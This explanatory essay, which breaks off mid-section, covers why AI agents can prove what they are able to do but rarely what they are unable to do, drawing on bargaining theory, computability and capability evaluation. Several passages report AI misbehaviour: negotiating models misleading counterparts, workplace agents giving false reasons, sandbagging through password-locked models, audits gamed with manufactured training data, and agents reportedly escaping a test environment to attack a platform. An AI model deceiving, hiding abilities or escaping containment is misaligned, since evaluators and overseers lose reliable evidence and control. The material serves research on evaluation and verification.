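# Why an AI agent can prove that it is able to do something but rarely that it is unable

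## Why bargaining agents need to prove their strength or weakness

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained model to take actions toward a goal, often for a person or a company. It can prove that it is able to do something by doing it once where others can check the result. But it can rarely prove that it is unable, because however often it fails, it might have succeeded with another prompt, a better tool or more training.

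The difference between proving ability and proving inability matters when agents bargain. When two agents divide a market, computing power or territory, the terms each will accept depend on what would happen if the talks failed, which depends on how strong each agent is. A strong agent usually wants others to believe it is strong, but a weak agent sometimes needs others to believe it is weak, for instance when a rival would rather strike first than live beside a strong neighbour. Game theorists and political scientists studied this problem long before AI agents existed, mostly for states and firms, and much of what they found also applies to software.

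### Why rational agents fight

War is the standard example. Fighting destroys lives and resources, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the spoils the war ends in. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) took the central puzzle about war to be why the two sides fail to find a deal they both prefer when one always exists.

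Fearon illustrates the claim with two players dividing $100. They can agree on a split or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, suppose that A wins a war with probability p, and that war costs A and B the shares a and b of the prize. A prefers any share above p − a to fighting, and B would rather concede any share below p + b than fight. Fearon calls the shares between these two limits the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, so it is never empty if fighting costs something. The result assumes that the prize is divisible and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. These conditions are fairly mild, since side payments can make most prizes divisible.

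Bargaining can fail when the two sides disagree about p. If each player in the $100 example is certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. Two rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so the disagreement must come from private information. One side knows something about its own army, plans or determination that the other does not. This doesn't fully explain the failure, because both sides would gain if the informed side told the other what it knows. Fearon's answer is that the informed side wants a good deal as well as peace, and being thought strong helps it get one. It therefore has a reason to claim strength whether or not it is strong, and the other side discounts the claim because it knows this.

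His historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought Russia would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. He was better informed, because Japan had superior intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew what a decade of reform had done for its own army. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia refused them. Telling the Russians that the Japanese army was good would have achieved nothing, since they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

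Fearon is more cautious about this part of his theory than later users of it tend to be. He reasons that if private information about strength were often decisive, diplomatic records should show leaders lowering their estimates of their own chances of victory when an opponent stands firm. He knew of no clear case, though leaders do revise their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. He also describes how war can start when both sides know each other's strength exactly but cannot make a binding promise to keep to a deal, a problem that better evidence about strength would not solve.

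### A contest over 100 points

In a small example, agents A and B compete for a prize of 100 points, and a fight takes 10 points from each of them. A is either strong or weak, and only A knows which. Game theorists call such private facts about a player its type. A strong A wins a fight with probability 0.7 and a weak A with probability 0.4. B makes one offer, and A either accepts it or fights.

If A is strong, A can expect 70 − 10 = 60 points from a fight and B can expect 30 − 10 = 20, so the bargaining range for A runs from 60 to 80 points. If A is weak, A can expect 40 − 10 = 30 points and B can expect 60 − 10 = 50, so the range for A runs from 30 to 50. No single division lies inside both ranges.

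Only two offers make sense for B. Anything below 30 provokes both types, anything between 30 and 60 wins over nobody whom 30 would not, and anything above 60 gives points away. If A accepts whenever the offer matches what it would get by fighting, the outcomes are these:

| B's offer to A | Weak A | Strong A | B's payoff if A is weak | B's payoff if A is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | accepts | fights | 70 | 20 |
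| 60 | accepts | accepts | 40 | 40 |

Let q be the probability B assigns to A being weak. The low offer is worth 70q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 50q to B, and the high offer is worth 40, so B does better with the low offer whenever q is above 0.4. If B thinks both types are equally likely, the low offer is worth 45 and B makes it. Half the time, A turns out to be strong and they fight. The fight leaves A with 60 points and B with 20 on average, a total of 80, whereas any agreement would have left them with a total of 100. The low offer was still B's better choice given what it knew.

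The gamble is more attractive when fighting costs less. If the cost to each side is c instead of 10, B prefers the low offer whenever q exceeds 2c / (30 + 2c). This threshold falls from about 0.67 when c is 30 to about 0.06 when c is 1, where B risks a fight even when it is nearly sure that A is strong. Fearon proves more generally that when the side making the demand has low enough costs of war, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

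Now suppose a strong A can demonstrate its strength in a way that a weak A cannot copy. B sees that a fight would bring it only 20, so it offers A 60 and keeps 40. If a strong A always demonstrates its strength when it can, B can also conclude that an A that demonstrates nothing is weak. B offers that A 30, which a weak A accepts, so neither case leads to a fight.

Who gains depends on how A and B divide the 20 points that the fight would have destroyed. If B makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, B gets all 20. A strong A then receives 60 from the deal, the same as it would have received by fighting, so it is indifferent to proving its strength. If A gets any share of the 20, it gains from the proof. An even split leaves A with 70 and B with 30, so a strong A would give up as many as 10 points for the means to prove its strength.

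This inference from silence can only hurt a weak A. When B put q below 0.4 and offered 60 to be safe, a weak A got 30 points more than fighting was worth to it. It loses those points once B treats silence as a sign of weakness. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a case with worse consequences, in which an AI system observes whether a defender is strong or weak and can verifiably reveal this to an attacker. The system always reveals strength, because doing so deters the attack. An attacker who receives no such signal therefore concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack.

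### Cheap talk and hard evidence

The example depended on a demonstration that a weak A could not copy, whereas a weak A can say anything a strong A can. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without losing anything, whether or not they are true. Suppose that A can announce "I am strong" before B makes its offer. If B responded by offering 60, a weak A would say the same and gain 30 points. B would therefore learn nothing from the announcement and would go back to offering 30. Fearon proves that, in his version of the game, no set of possible announcements changes the demand or the risk of war, provided that the side making the demand does not choose it at random.

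Talk becomes more effective as the parties' interests align, a point that *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) takes from the economic literature. Repeated dealings can also make an honest reputation worth keeping. In one-off bargaining over a fixed prize, the parties' interests are opposed and they have no future dealings in which a reputation would help them.

Current AI agents already behave much as the theory of cheap talk predicts, at least as speakers. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of language models haggle over groceries, each with a private limit on the price it would accept. In some runs, one side knew both limits and the other knew only its own. A judge model scored the informed side's honesty about its limit from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to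 the score for technically true but misleading statements. Even so, the uninformed side ended up with the larger share, mostly because it opened with bolder offers. When the researchers trained a small open model to maximise its profit, it struck better deals and became less honest.

Agents can also mislead without being instructed to. In *Trilemma* (2026), personal AI agents in a simulated workplace learned from private messages that the employee they worked for avoided a certain colleague. Of the 135 agents that acted on this preference, 107 gave false reasons for their staffing choices or falsely presented a true consideration as their real reason.

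States try to make their statements credible by backing them with action. A government that mobilises troops spends money and puts its reputation at stake, and a government that did not mean to fight might be unwilling to do either. Mobilising is therefore evidence that a government is willing to fight. Unfortunately, the most convincing signals are often those that create a real risk of war.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, describe hard evidence as information that "establishes facts regardless of the incentives of the presenter". Its holder can withhold it but cannot fake it. A lawyer wants to win whether or not the client is innocent, so the judge learns nothing from the lawyer's assurances, but a genuine document can settle the matter. If A is strong, it needs hard evidence to prove its strength.

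### What software can offer as evidence

States have hard evidence of their strength, but much of it is too dangerous to show. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) models a country whose army may be strong or weak and which also has a vulnerable point in one of two places. Foreign inspectors could confirm that the army is strong, but they would also learn where the vulnerable point is, and their government could then attack it by surprise. A strong country may therefore keep the inspectors out, which leads to war if the other side already thought the country was unlikely to be strong. Japan faced a similar choice in 1904.

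Software might do better because, unlike an army, it can be copied exactly for testing, and the copy contains everything that determines how the program will behave on a given input. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that advanced AI agents could let their counterparts inspect copies of them, and that the copies could report back only the facts needed to reach a bargain. A branch of game theory already studies programs that read each other's code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) analyse one such program, which cooperates only if it finds a formal proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. They add that access in practice is mostly partial, so one agent can send queries to another without seeing what is inside it. It is also hard for an agent to know that the copy it inspects is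 the agent it will face.

Cryptography offers tools for both difficulties. The prover is the party that wants others to accept a statement, and the checker (cryptographers say "verifier") tests the proof. The prover usually wants to make statements about a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds.

A weight commitment is a published cryptographic value that ties a model's owner to specific weights without revealing them. It can be a hash, a short string computed from the weights so that nobody can feasibly find different weights that produce the same string. An owner who later swaps in another model therefore can't make it match the published value.

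A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) sets out the standard definition, in which the prover shows that it holds a secret object, the witness, that has a stated and easily checked relation to some public information. An honest prover almost always succeeds, and a prover without a valid witness almost never does. The checker learns nothing about the witness from the exchange, because it could have produced a convincing imitation of the whole exchange alone.

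*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes how to combine the two tools. A company publishes a commitment to its model, then attaches to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model's weights. A strong A could use the same method to show that its model had solved a hard problem without revealing the model or its weak points. Producing the proof takes far more computing time than running the model, as *zkComposer* (2026) notes.

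How far this helps depends on whether strength in a conflict can be reduced to statements that a prover can make and a checker can test. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein doubts that it can. Test scores do not translate into odds of victory, there is no record of past conflicts to learn from, and the inner workings of AI systems are opaque, so he expects bluffing to have more effect with AI than it does between states. Clifton also sees limits, because an agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that only a computationally demanding simulation would reveal it, and an agent racing against rivals may not have time to make itself transparent. These doubts are about using proven facts to forecast who would win. They don't refute the more modest claim that an agent can prove particular facts about what its model has done.

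Even flawless evidence may be able to prove only that an agent can do something, not that it can't. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of a person who either can or cannot play the piano. A pianist can play a classical sonata or bang on the keys at random, while someone who can't play can only bang. Playing a sonata therefore proves that the person is a pianist, but banging doesn't prove that they aren't. Similarly, a strong A can prove its strength, although it may have reasons not to. A weak A that needs B to believe it is weak can show B its failures, but a strong A could have produced all of them on purpose.

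## Why one example proves an existence claim but not a universal one

The difference between playing a sonata and banging on the keys also appears in arithmetic, where nobody has a motive to pretend. The number 8,051 has a divisor other than 1 and itself, and anyone can confirm this by multiplying 83 by 97. The number 8,053 has no such divisor, but no single multiplication shows that. Someone could try 2, 3, 4 and so on and fail each time, but every number from 2 to 82 also fails to divide 8,051.

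### One test and two claims

Both statements rest on the same test. Let R(a, w) be a relation that a program can always decide in finitely many steps, where a is a problem and w is a candidate answer. In the example, a is the number, and w passes if it divides a and lies strictly between 1 and a. Two opposite claims about a are then possible:

- Some w passes. This is an existence claim, in symbols ∃w R(a, w).
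- No w passes. This is a universal claim, in symbols ∀w ¬R(a, w), because it means that every w fails.

The existence claim (some w passes the test) and the universal claim (every w fails it) are negations of each other, so exactly one of them is true. A w that passes is called a witness, the same kind of object that the prover keeps secret in a zero-knowledge proof. Showing a witness proves the existence claim and refutes the universal one, and the checker only has to run the test once. Showing one w that fails settles neither claim, because another w may still pass. A list of failures proves the universal claim only if the checker knows that the list includes every possible w. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses this pair of claims to compare computer security with mathematics.

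For an AI agent, *a* can be a model and a task, and *w* a way of using the model, such as a prompt, a set of tools and an amount of computing time. The test is to run the model that way and grade the result. The claim that the model can do the task is then an existence claim, and the claim that it can't is a universal one. How many ways of using the model should count is a matter of definition.

A negatively worded claim can still be an existence claim. "This model sometimes gets this problem wrong" is an example, so one recorded failure proves it. One success doesn't prove "This model always gets this problem right", because that claim is universal despite its positive wording. A weak agent can therefore prove quite easily that it is unreliable, but it cannot use an example to prove that nobody could get it to succeed.

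### When checking every case is possible

Some universal claims can be proved by checking every case. For example, a network with 20 input bits has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. At a thousand inputs per second, a checker can test them all in about 17 minutes. If they all fail, this proves the universal claim that no input passes the test.

Language models have far too many possible inputs to test them all. They read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, different prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. A computer that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵ of them.

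Random sampling gives weaker assurance. If a tester draws a million of these prompts at random and none succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million would succeed. But that could still be up to about 3 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁴ of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts, and the inability claim is that none would. The bound also applies only to prompts chosen at random, and someone who wants the model to succeed will not choose them that way.

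### Programs that may never stop

The last example had a finite number of prompts, but computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out, also covers searches with no upper limit. It calls an existence claim about a decidable test a Σ₁ ("Sigma-1") statement and the matching universal claim a Π₁ ("Pi-1") statement. Kang and Kim explain that the letters come from an old notation that wrote "some" as a sum and "every" as a product. The 1 means that the statement has a single block of "some" or "every". "Some input leads to a success within some number of steps" still counts as one block, because a single number can encode both the input and the number of steps. Including the number of steps guarantees that each test ends.

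The standard example is whether a program ever halts. Consider a program that searches for positive whole numbers with a⁵ + b⁵ + c⁵ + d⁵ = e⁵ and stops when it finds some. It eventually stops, since 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, and anyone with a calculator can check that. A similar program that searches for a³ + b³ = c³ runs forever. Watching it run would never establish this, because at every moment it looks like a program that is about to succeed. Mathematicians know it never stops only because of a proof, which goes back to Euler, that no such cubes exist.

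In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether any given program halts on a given input. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts on its own text. D runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. So when D runs on its own text, it halts exactly when H outputs no. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

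A halting run is a finite witness that a program halts, but no type of finite, checkable witness can cover every program that runs forever. If one did, a computer could search for a halting run and for a non-halting witness at the same time. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the computer would solve the halting problem, which no computer can do.

A more intelligent search does not remove this limit. Kang and Kim consider a program that proposes candidates for each problem, tests them, and gives up after a number of attempts it computes in advance. Its "yes" is right because it has found a witness. But if no program can decide the whole class of problems, its "no" is wrong for infinitely many of them. If there were only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could list them in a table, and the search and the table together would decide every case. This holds whether the candidates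 come in numerical order or from a model that has learned from every known success. However, a better model finds more of the witnesses within its budget, and the result does not show how common the remaining mistakes would be in practice.

Kang and Kim apply this to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment beforehand, but each passed test showed only that nothing escaped in that one case. The agents then chained together vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

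### How a logic puzzle becomes a neural network

A fixed neural network does not run forever, so the halting problem doesn't apply to it directly. Complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with its size, makes a similar distinction for finite problems. NP is the class of existence claims whose witnesses are short and quick to check, meaning that their length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The matching universal claims form the class coNP. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP translates efficiently into it, so a quick method for one NP-complete problem would solve all of NP quickly. "coNP-complete" is defined the same way for coNP.

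In a ReLU network, a common type of neural network, each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero, so that ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Some nodes may skip the last step. The reachability problem is whether some permitted input produces an output in a given region, where linear inequalities define both the permitted inputs and the region. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that this problem is NP-complete and repairs gaps in earlier proofs.

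One of the gaps was that an input reaching the region may not work as a witness, because inputs are real numbers and a real number may take endlessly many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange therefore start from a different witness, a list of which ReLU nodes pass their sum on and which output zero. Once the list is fixed, the network behaves like a set of linear equations, and standard methods quickly find a suitable input if there is one. Those methods also guarantee that when a suitable input exists, at least one has a short description, so an input can serve as a witness too. If a network has only a few ReLU nodes, a checker can go through every possible list and settle the universal claim as well.

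The other half of the proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3SAT, is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula made of three-part clauses, such as:

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃ or x₄)

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Small pieces of network can then do the work of the logical words:

- "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
- "x or y or z" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
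- "And" becomes a sum. The total y of the three clauses is 3 exactly when each clause outputs 1.
- A further piece computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ for each input, which is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or exactly 1.

The target region is y = 3 with every output of the last piece equal to 0. Three inputs show how this works:

| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | Clause outputs | y | Outputs of the 0-or-1 check | In the target region? |
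|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | all 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | all 0 | no |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | all −½ | no |

The row of halves shows why the network needs the 0-or-1 check. Without it, an input that corresponds to no choice of true and false would reach y = 3. Sälzer and Lange found that the check in an earlier version of the construction, by Katz and colleagues, let through every value between 0 and 1.

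With the check in place, some input reaches the target region exactly when some choice of values satisfies the formula. A fast general method for deciding reachability would therefore solve 3SAT quickly too, and 3SAT is NP-complete. Four variables allow only 16 choices, but 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Reachability remains NP-complete even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange show this for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows it for networks with many layers of only four nodes each and one input between 0 and 1. The digits of that input can encode a row of true and false values. With one node per layer, the problem becomes easy.

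By contrast, Wurm (2024) proved in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that several universal claims about ReLU networks are coNP-complete. These include the claims that every permitted input leads to a permitted output, that a network assigns the same category to every input within a given distance of a reference input (robustness), and that two networks compute the same function. A violation of any of these claims has a short witness, such as an input on which the two networks differ.

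These results are about networks that take an input of fixed size. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps an internal state, so its input can be of any length. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) proves that no program can decide, for every such network, whether it accepts any sequence at all. The problem goes from hard to undecidable because the length of the input is no longer limited.

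### Real computers are finite

The halting problem seems irrelevant to real computers because they all have limited memory. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it receives no further input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. Someone who could follow it for 2ⁿ steps would know which. Kang and Kim accept that Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to such a machine, and that going through every state would count as a proof.

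They reply that nobody can do this. A single kilobyte of memory allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, and real machines have billions of bits. Anyone trying to prove that success is impossible would leave so many states untested that the number might as well be infinite, but one success is enough to prove that it is possible.

The reply is convincing for large systems, but the objection holds for small ones, and an agent simple enough to test exhaustively can prove what it is unable to do. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, find a similar division for filters on language model output. For some rules, no filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one if the model can produce texts of any length. If the texts have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, though it may be impractical to build.

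Because computers are finite, the question shifts from what is possible to what is feasible with limited time and memory. NP and coNP apply to this second question, but the theory there is less firmly established.

### An assumption about short proofs

Unlike Turing's theorem, the claim that some true statements in coNP lack short proofs is unproved. Suppose that every true statement of the form "this network never reaches that region" had a short proof that a computer could check quickly. Such proofs would be witnesses for universal claims, and because deciding these claims is coNP-complete, all of coNP would lie inside NP. Most complexity theorists expect that NP and coNP differ, which would rule this out.

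The conjecture is related to the P versus NP problem, which is whether every claim with quickly checkable witnesses can also be decided quickly. If P equals NP, then NP also equals coNP, because a quick method of deciding a claim establishes a "no" as well as a "yes". P versus NP is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems and was still open in late November 2026. A proof that P and NP differ would not settle the conjecture, since NP and coNP could still be equal.

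If NP and coNP were equal, every true inability claim about a ReLU network of the kind Wurm studied would have a short proof, but a single failed attempt would still not be that proof. One success proves an existence claim, while one failure does not prove its negation, and this holds without any assumption about complexity.

### Proofs that cover every case at once

Many universal claims have short proofs. For example, the output y of the network built from the logic formula can never exceed 3. It is the sum of three clause outputs, each of which is 1 minus a ReLU. A ReLU is never negative, so no clause output can exceed 1. This argument covers infinitely many inputs, even though deciding whether y can reach its upper bound is hard for large formulas of the same kind.

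The usual way to prove that a step-by-step program can never reach some state is to find an invariant, a property that stays true throughout the run. For example, suppose a program starts with the number 0 and at each step either adds 6 or subtracts 10, depending on its input. No sequence of inputs can bring it to 15, because 15 is odd and the number starts even and stays even after every step. Testing all 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 steps would not prove this, since it would leave open what happens at step 21.

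Kang and Kim list the three things such a proof must establish. The property holds at the start, since 0 is even. Every step preserves it, since adding 6 to an even number or subtracting 10 from it gives another even number. The property excludes the outcome in question, since 15 is not even. Each check concerns one state or one step, but together they cover runs of any length. Engineers have used proofs of this kind to verify an operating system kernel and a compiler.

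Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but a proof may still be possible for a particular program. For example, mathematicians have proved that the search for cubes never ends. However, for any consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check, some true universal claims have no proof in that system.

A proof is also a finite object that others can check, so it is a witness for the claim that a proof exists. An agent could hand one over just as it hands over a solved problem. Finding a proof may be much harder, though, and failing to find one does not show that there is none. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system from the start so that its safety can be proved, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

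The same advice would suit an agent that expects to have to prove that it can't do something. An inability that follows from a simple feature of the agent's design may be provable in a few lines, but one that merely results from training gives a proof no such feature to start from. Sälzer and Lange note that all known exact methods for deciding reachability scale poorly to large networks.

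## What it means to say that an AI can or cannot do something

The claim "the model can't do this" is too vague to prove. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that model testing became an important field, with regulatory attention and government funding, before anyone had examined what it means for a model to be able to do something.

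### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose a company says that its model can factor numbers of about 20 digits, which means finding the primes that multiply to give them. It could mean any of four things:

1. The model gave this output to this input.
2. The model solved this task.
3. Used in one stated way, the model solves at least a share p of the tasks in a random draw from a distribution D. Here D could be the rule "multiply two random ten-digit primes".
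4. Some way of using the model brings it to that share.

The first claim only reports what happened, and a log of the exchange supports it. The second adds that the output was correct.

The third claim is about a rate, which a single attempt can't establish. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists reasons why a model may fail an item it would usually get right, such as an unstable run, ambiguous wording, or a grading program that misreads the answer. A model can also succeed by luck. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore sorts tasks by the probability that the model solves them within a fixed computing budget. If the probability is practically zero, the task counts as impossible for that model, and if it is above a chosen threshold, the model counts as having the capability. A success on a task between these limits may be a lucky guess.

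The budget matters because more attempts give a model more chances to succeed. A model that factors a number on 1% of its attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 459 independent attempts. It can check each answer by multiplying the factors, then return the correct one. If the answers couldn't be checked, the model would have no way to pick the correct one from 459 candidates.

The fourth claim differs from the third because it does not specify how to use the model. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that if a claim about a model's capabilities omits how the testers used the model, it is a claim about only one test configuration. They examined 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models and estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Among the full-text articles on models that can reason at length before answering,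 only 21% reported whether that feature was on.

Small handicaps can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, only 39% of it remains. They call independence a simplification because a good setting can make up for a bad one. They did not repeat any of the tests, so they don't show that the published conclusions are wrong. But if a paper reports that "AI fails at diagnosis" after testing a cheap model without tools, its evidence supports a claim of the third kind, not its conclusion that a claim of the fourth kind is false.

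### Capability and inability defined

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, computing time and further training to bring out what a model can do. Let E be the set of elicitation methods that count, and let s(M, e) be the probability that model M, used by method e, solves a random task from D. The two opposite claims are then:

- Capability: some e in E reaches p, or in symbols ∃e ∈ E: s(M, e) ≥ p.
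- Inability: every e in E falls short of p, or in symbols ∀e ∈ E: s(M, e) < p.

A capability claim sets a lower bound on what the model can do, and an inability claim sets an upper bound.

Whether a model can do a task depends as much on the choice of E as on the model. Two people can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the model can do the task, because one counts further training as a fair method and the other doesn't. Adding methods to E can turn an inability into a capability but never the reverse. If E has no limits, the definition becomes useless, because E then includes the method "ignore the model and run a factoring program". A sensible E therefore limits cost and outside help. For example, it could include every method that costs less than $10 million and uses only public software.

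Some researchers instead define capability by an average. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average performance over a range of questions and prompts is clearly above a baseline. A model that scores 80% with one prompt and 2% with each of 99 others averages about 2.8%, so it could have a capability when judged by its best prompt but lack it when judged by its average. A tester could estimate the average by sampling prompts, so a low average would be no harder to prove than a high one. The average is a reasonable guide to what a casual user will experience but a poor guide to what an opponent will do, because an opponent who finds the good prompt will keep using it.

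*The Master Key Hypothesis* also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only by training. This distinction leaves training out of E in the definition above. That may suit a study of what a model already contains, but a bargaining opponent with time to train its model before a fight could add capabilities that are now absent.

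### Two sources of the asymmetry

If a claim covers only one procedure for using a model, a low success rate is as easy to prove as a high one. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 tasks at random and the model solves 900 of them. The tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is within about two percentage points of 90%. If the model solves only 100, the tester can be equally confident that the true rate is within about two points of 10%. An agent can therefore prove that the model, used in this way, solves fewer than 15% of such tasks, even though this is a claim about failure.

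| Claim | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave output y to input x | a reliable record | a reliable record |
| The model solved task x on this attempt | checking its answer | checking its answer |
| Used by method e, it reaches share p on D | a large enough random sample | a large enough random sample |
| Some method in E brings it to share p | one method that does | showing that every method in E falls short |

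If "can" means that at least one method gets a model to a threshold score, ability is easier to prove than inability. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and the model scores 4% on plain questions, 11% with worked examples in the prompt, and 38% with a calculator. Even if all three scores are accurate, a fourth method might still reach 50%. If further training then raises the score to 62%, that result proves the capability despite the earlier scores. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) draws an inner boundary around the performance that tests have brought out and an outer boundary around what might still be possible. Better elicitation moves the inner boundary outwards, and the remaining gap represents what nobody has tested.

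The first source of this asymmetry is the quantifier over E ("some" or "every"). The asymmetry would exist even if the model had no stake in the result, as it would for a thermostat with an undocumented menu.

The second source is the agent's power to fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Laboratories study it by training models to hide an ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes the common method, "password locking", in which a model learns to answer correctly when its prompt contains a certain string and to do badly otherwise. A password of twelve random lowercase letters has about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ possibilities, and a tester who tried a thousand a second would need about three million years to go through them. Every ordinary test would accurately record a low score, but the claim that the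 model is unable would still be false if E includes prompts that contain the password.

Training can often break such a lock without the password, because a few correct demonstrations are enough to recover the hidden ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) gets similar results on password-locked models by editing their internal activity while they run. It treats tests that work only through a model's inputs as lower bounds, and follows an earlier argument by Che and colleagues that tampering with a model's insides gives an estimate closer to an upper bound. A successful edit proves a capability, because it is a method in E that reaches p, but failed edits give only an estimate of the upper bound, because other possible edits remain untried.

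Sandbagging works through the first source, since a model with a hidden ability is one for which some untried method would succeed. But it also makes failures weaker evidence of inability. If an ordinary model fails under ten quite different methods, an eleventh looks less promising. Ten failures tell us less when the model recognises that it is being tested and has a reason to look weak, because they may all have the same cause, and that cause may be absent outside the test.

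Although an agent can fail on purpose at something it can do, it can't choose to succeed at something it is unable to do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) bases a theory of how to control AI agents on this fact, and states that capabilities "can be concealed but not counterfeited". The paper's model assumes that this is true of tests, but real tests don't always satisfy the assumption. An agent that knows the answer key can appear to have many abilities it lacks.

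### When one correct answer is enough

A single input and its output can prove a capability if others can check the output, a correct output is hard to find by luck, the task was chosen only after the model was finalized, and nobody else supplied the answer. Each condition rules out a way a weak agent could pass.

Whether an agent can prove an ability depends partly on whether others can check the result. An agent might produce an excellent, detailed plan for defeating a rival's cyber defences, but the rival can't tell whether it would work without trying it. If the agent broke into a test copy of the same defences, both sides could see that it had succeeded.

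#### The lucky guess

Suppose a guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. For example, an agent that answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin gets them all right with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. When m is 20, a single guess has about a one in a million chance of success, but the checker also has to consider attempts it never sees. If a million agents each guess once, there is a 61% chance that at least one is right, and that agent can present its answer as proof of skill. In general, the probability that at least one of k guesses succeeds is at most k × 2⁻ᵐ. When m is 100, even a billion billion guesses have less than a one in a trillion chance of including a right answer.

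m must reflect the best guess available to someone who lacks the ability, which can be much better than a random guess. A 20-letter password has about 94 bits if a machine chose the letters at random. If a person chose it, an attacker with a list of popular phrases may need only a few thousand guesses.

#### The stored answer

A table of a thousand questions with their answers scores 100% on those questions and 0% on any others. Harder questions don't prevent this, because the table's maker may have copied the answers from someone who worked them out. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that knowing the test data in advance can defeat even tests that use strong cryptography. In the schemes it attacks, a company commits to a model and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the model performs well on an auditor's data. If the company sees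 that data before it commits, it can manufacture training data to match. Honest training on the manufactured data produces a model that passes the audit. In one experiment, the model was more than 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on new samples from the same distribution.

The zero-knowledge proof correctly established a statement about a fixed list of examples, but the auditor wanted a statement about D. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly open to attacks of this kind. They propose using test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The simplest way to get such data is to fix the model first, for instance with a weight commitment, and draw the tasks afterwards. If a checker then picks one task at random from 10³⁰, an agent that has stored a trillion answers has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of having the right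 one.

Factoring suits this procedure well. The checker can choose two large primes in secret, multiply them, and send only the product. That takes a fraction of a second, and the checker knows that no list contains the answer.

#### The hired expert

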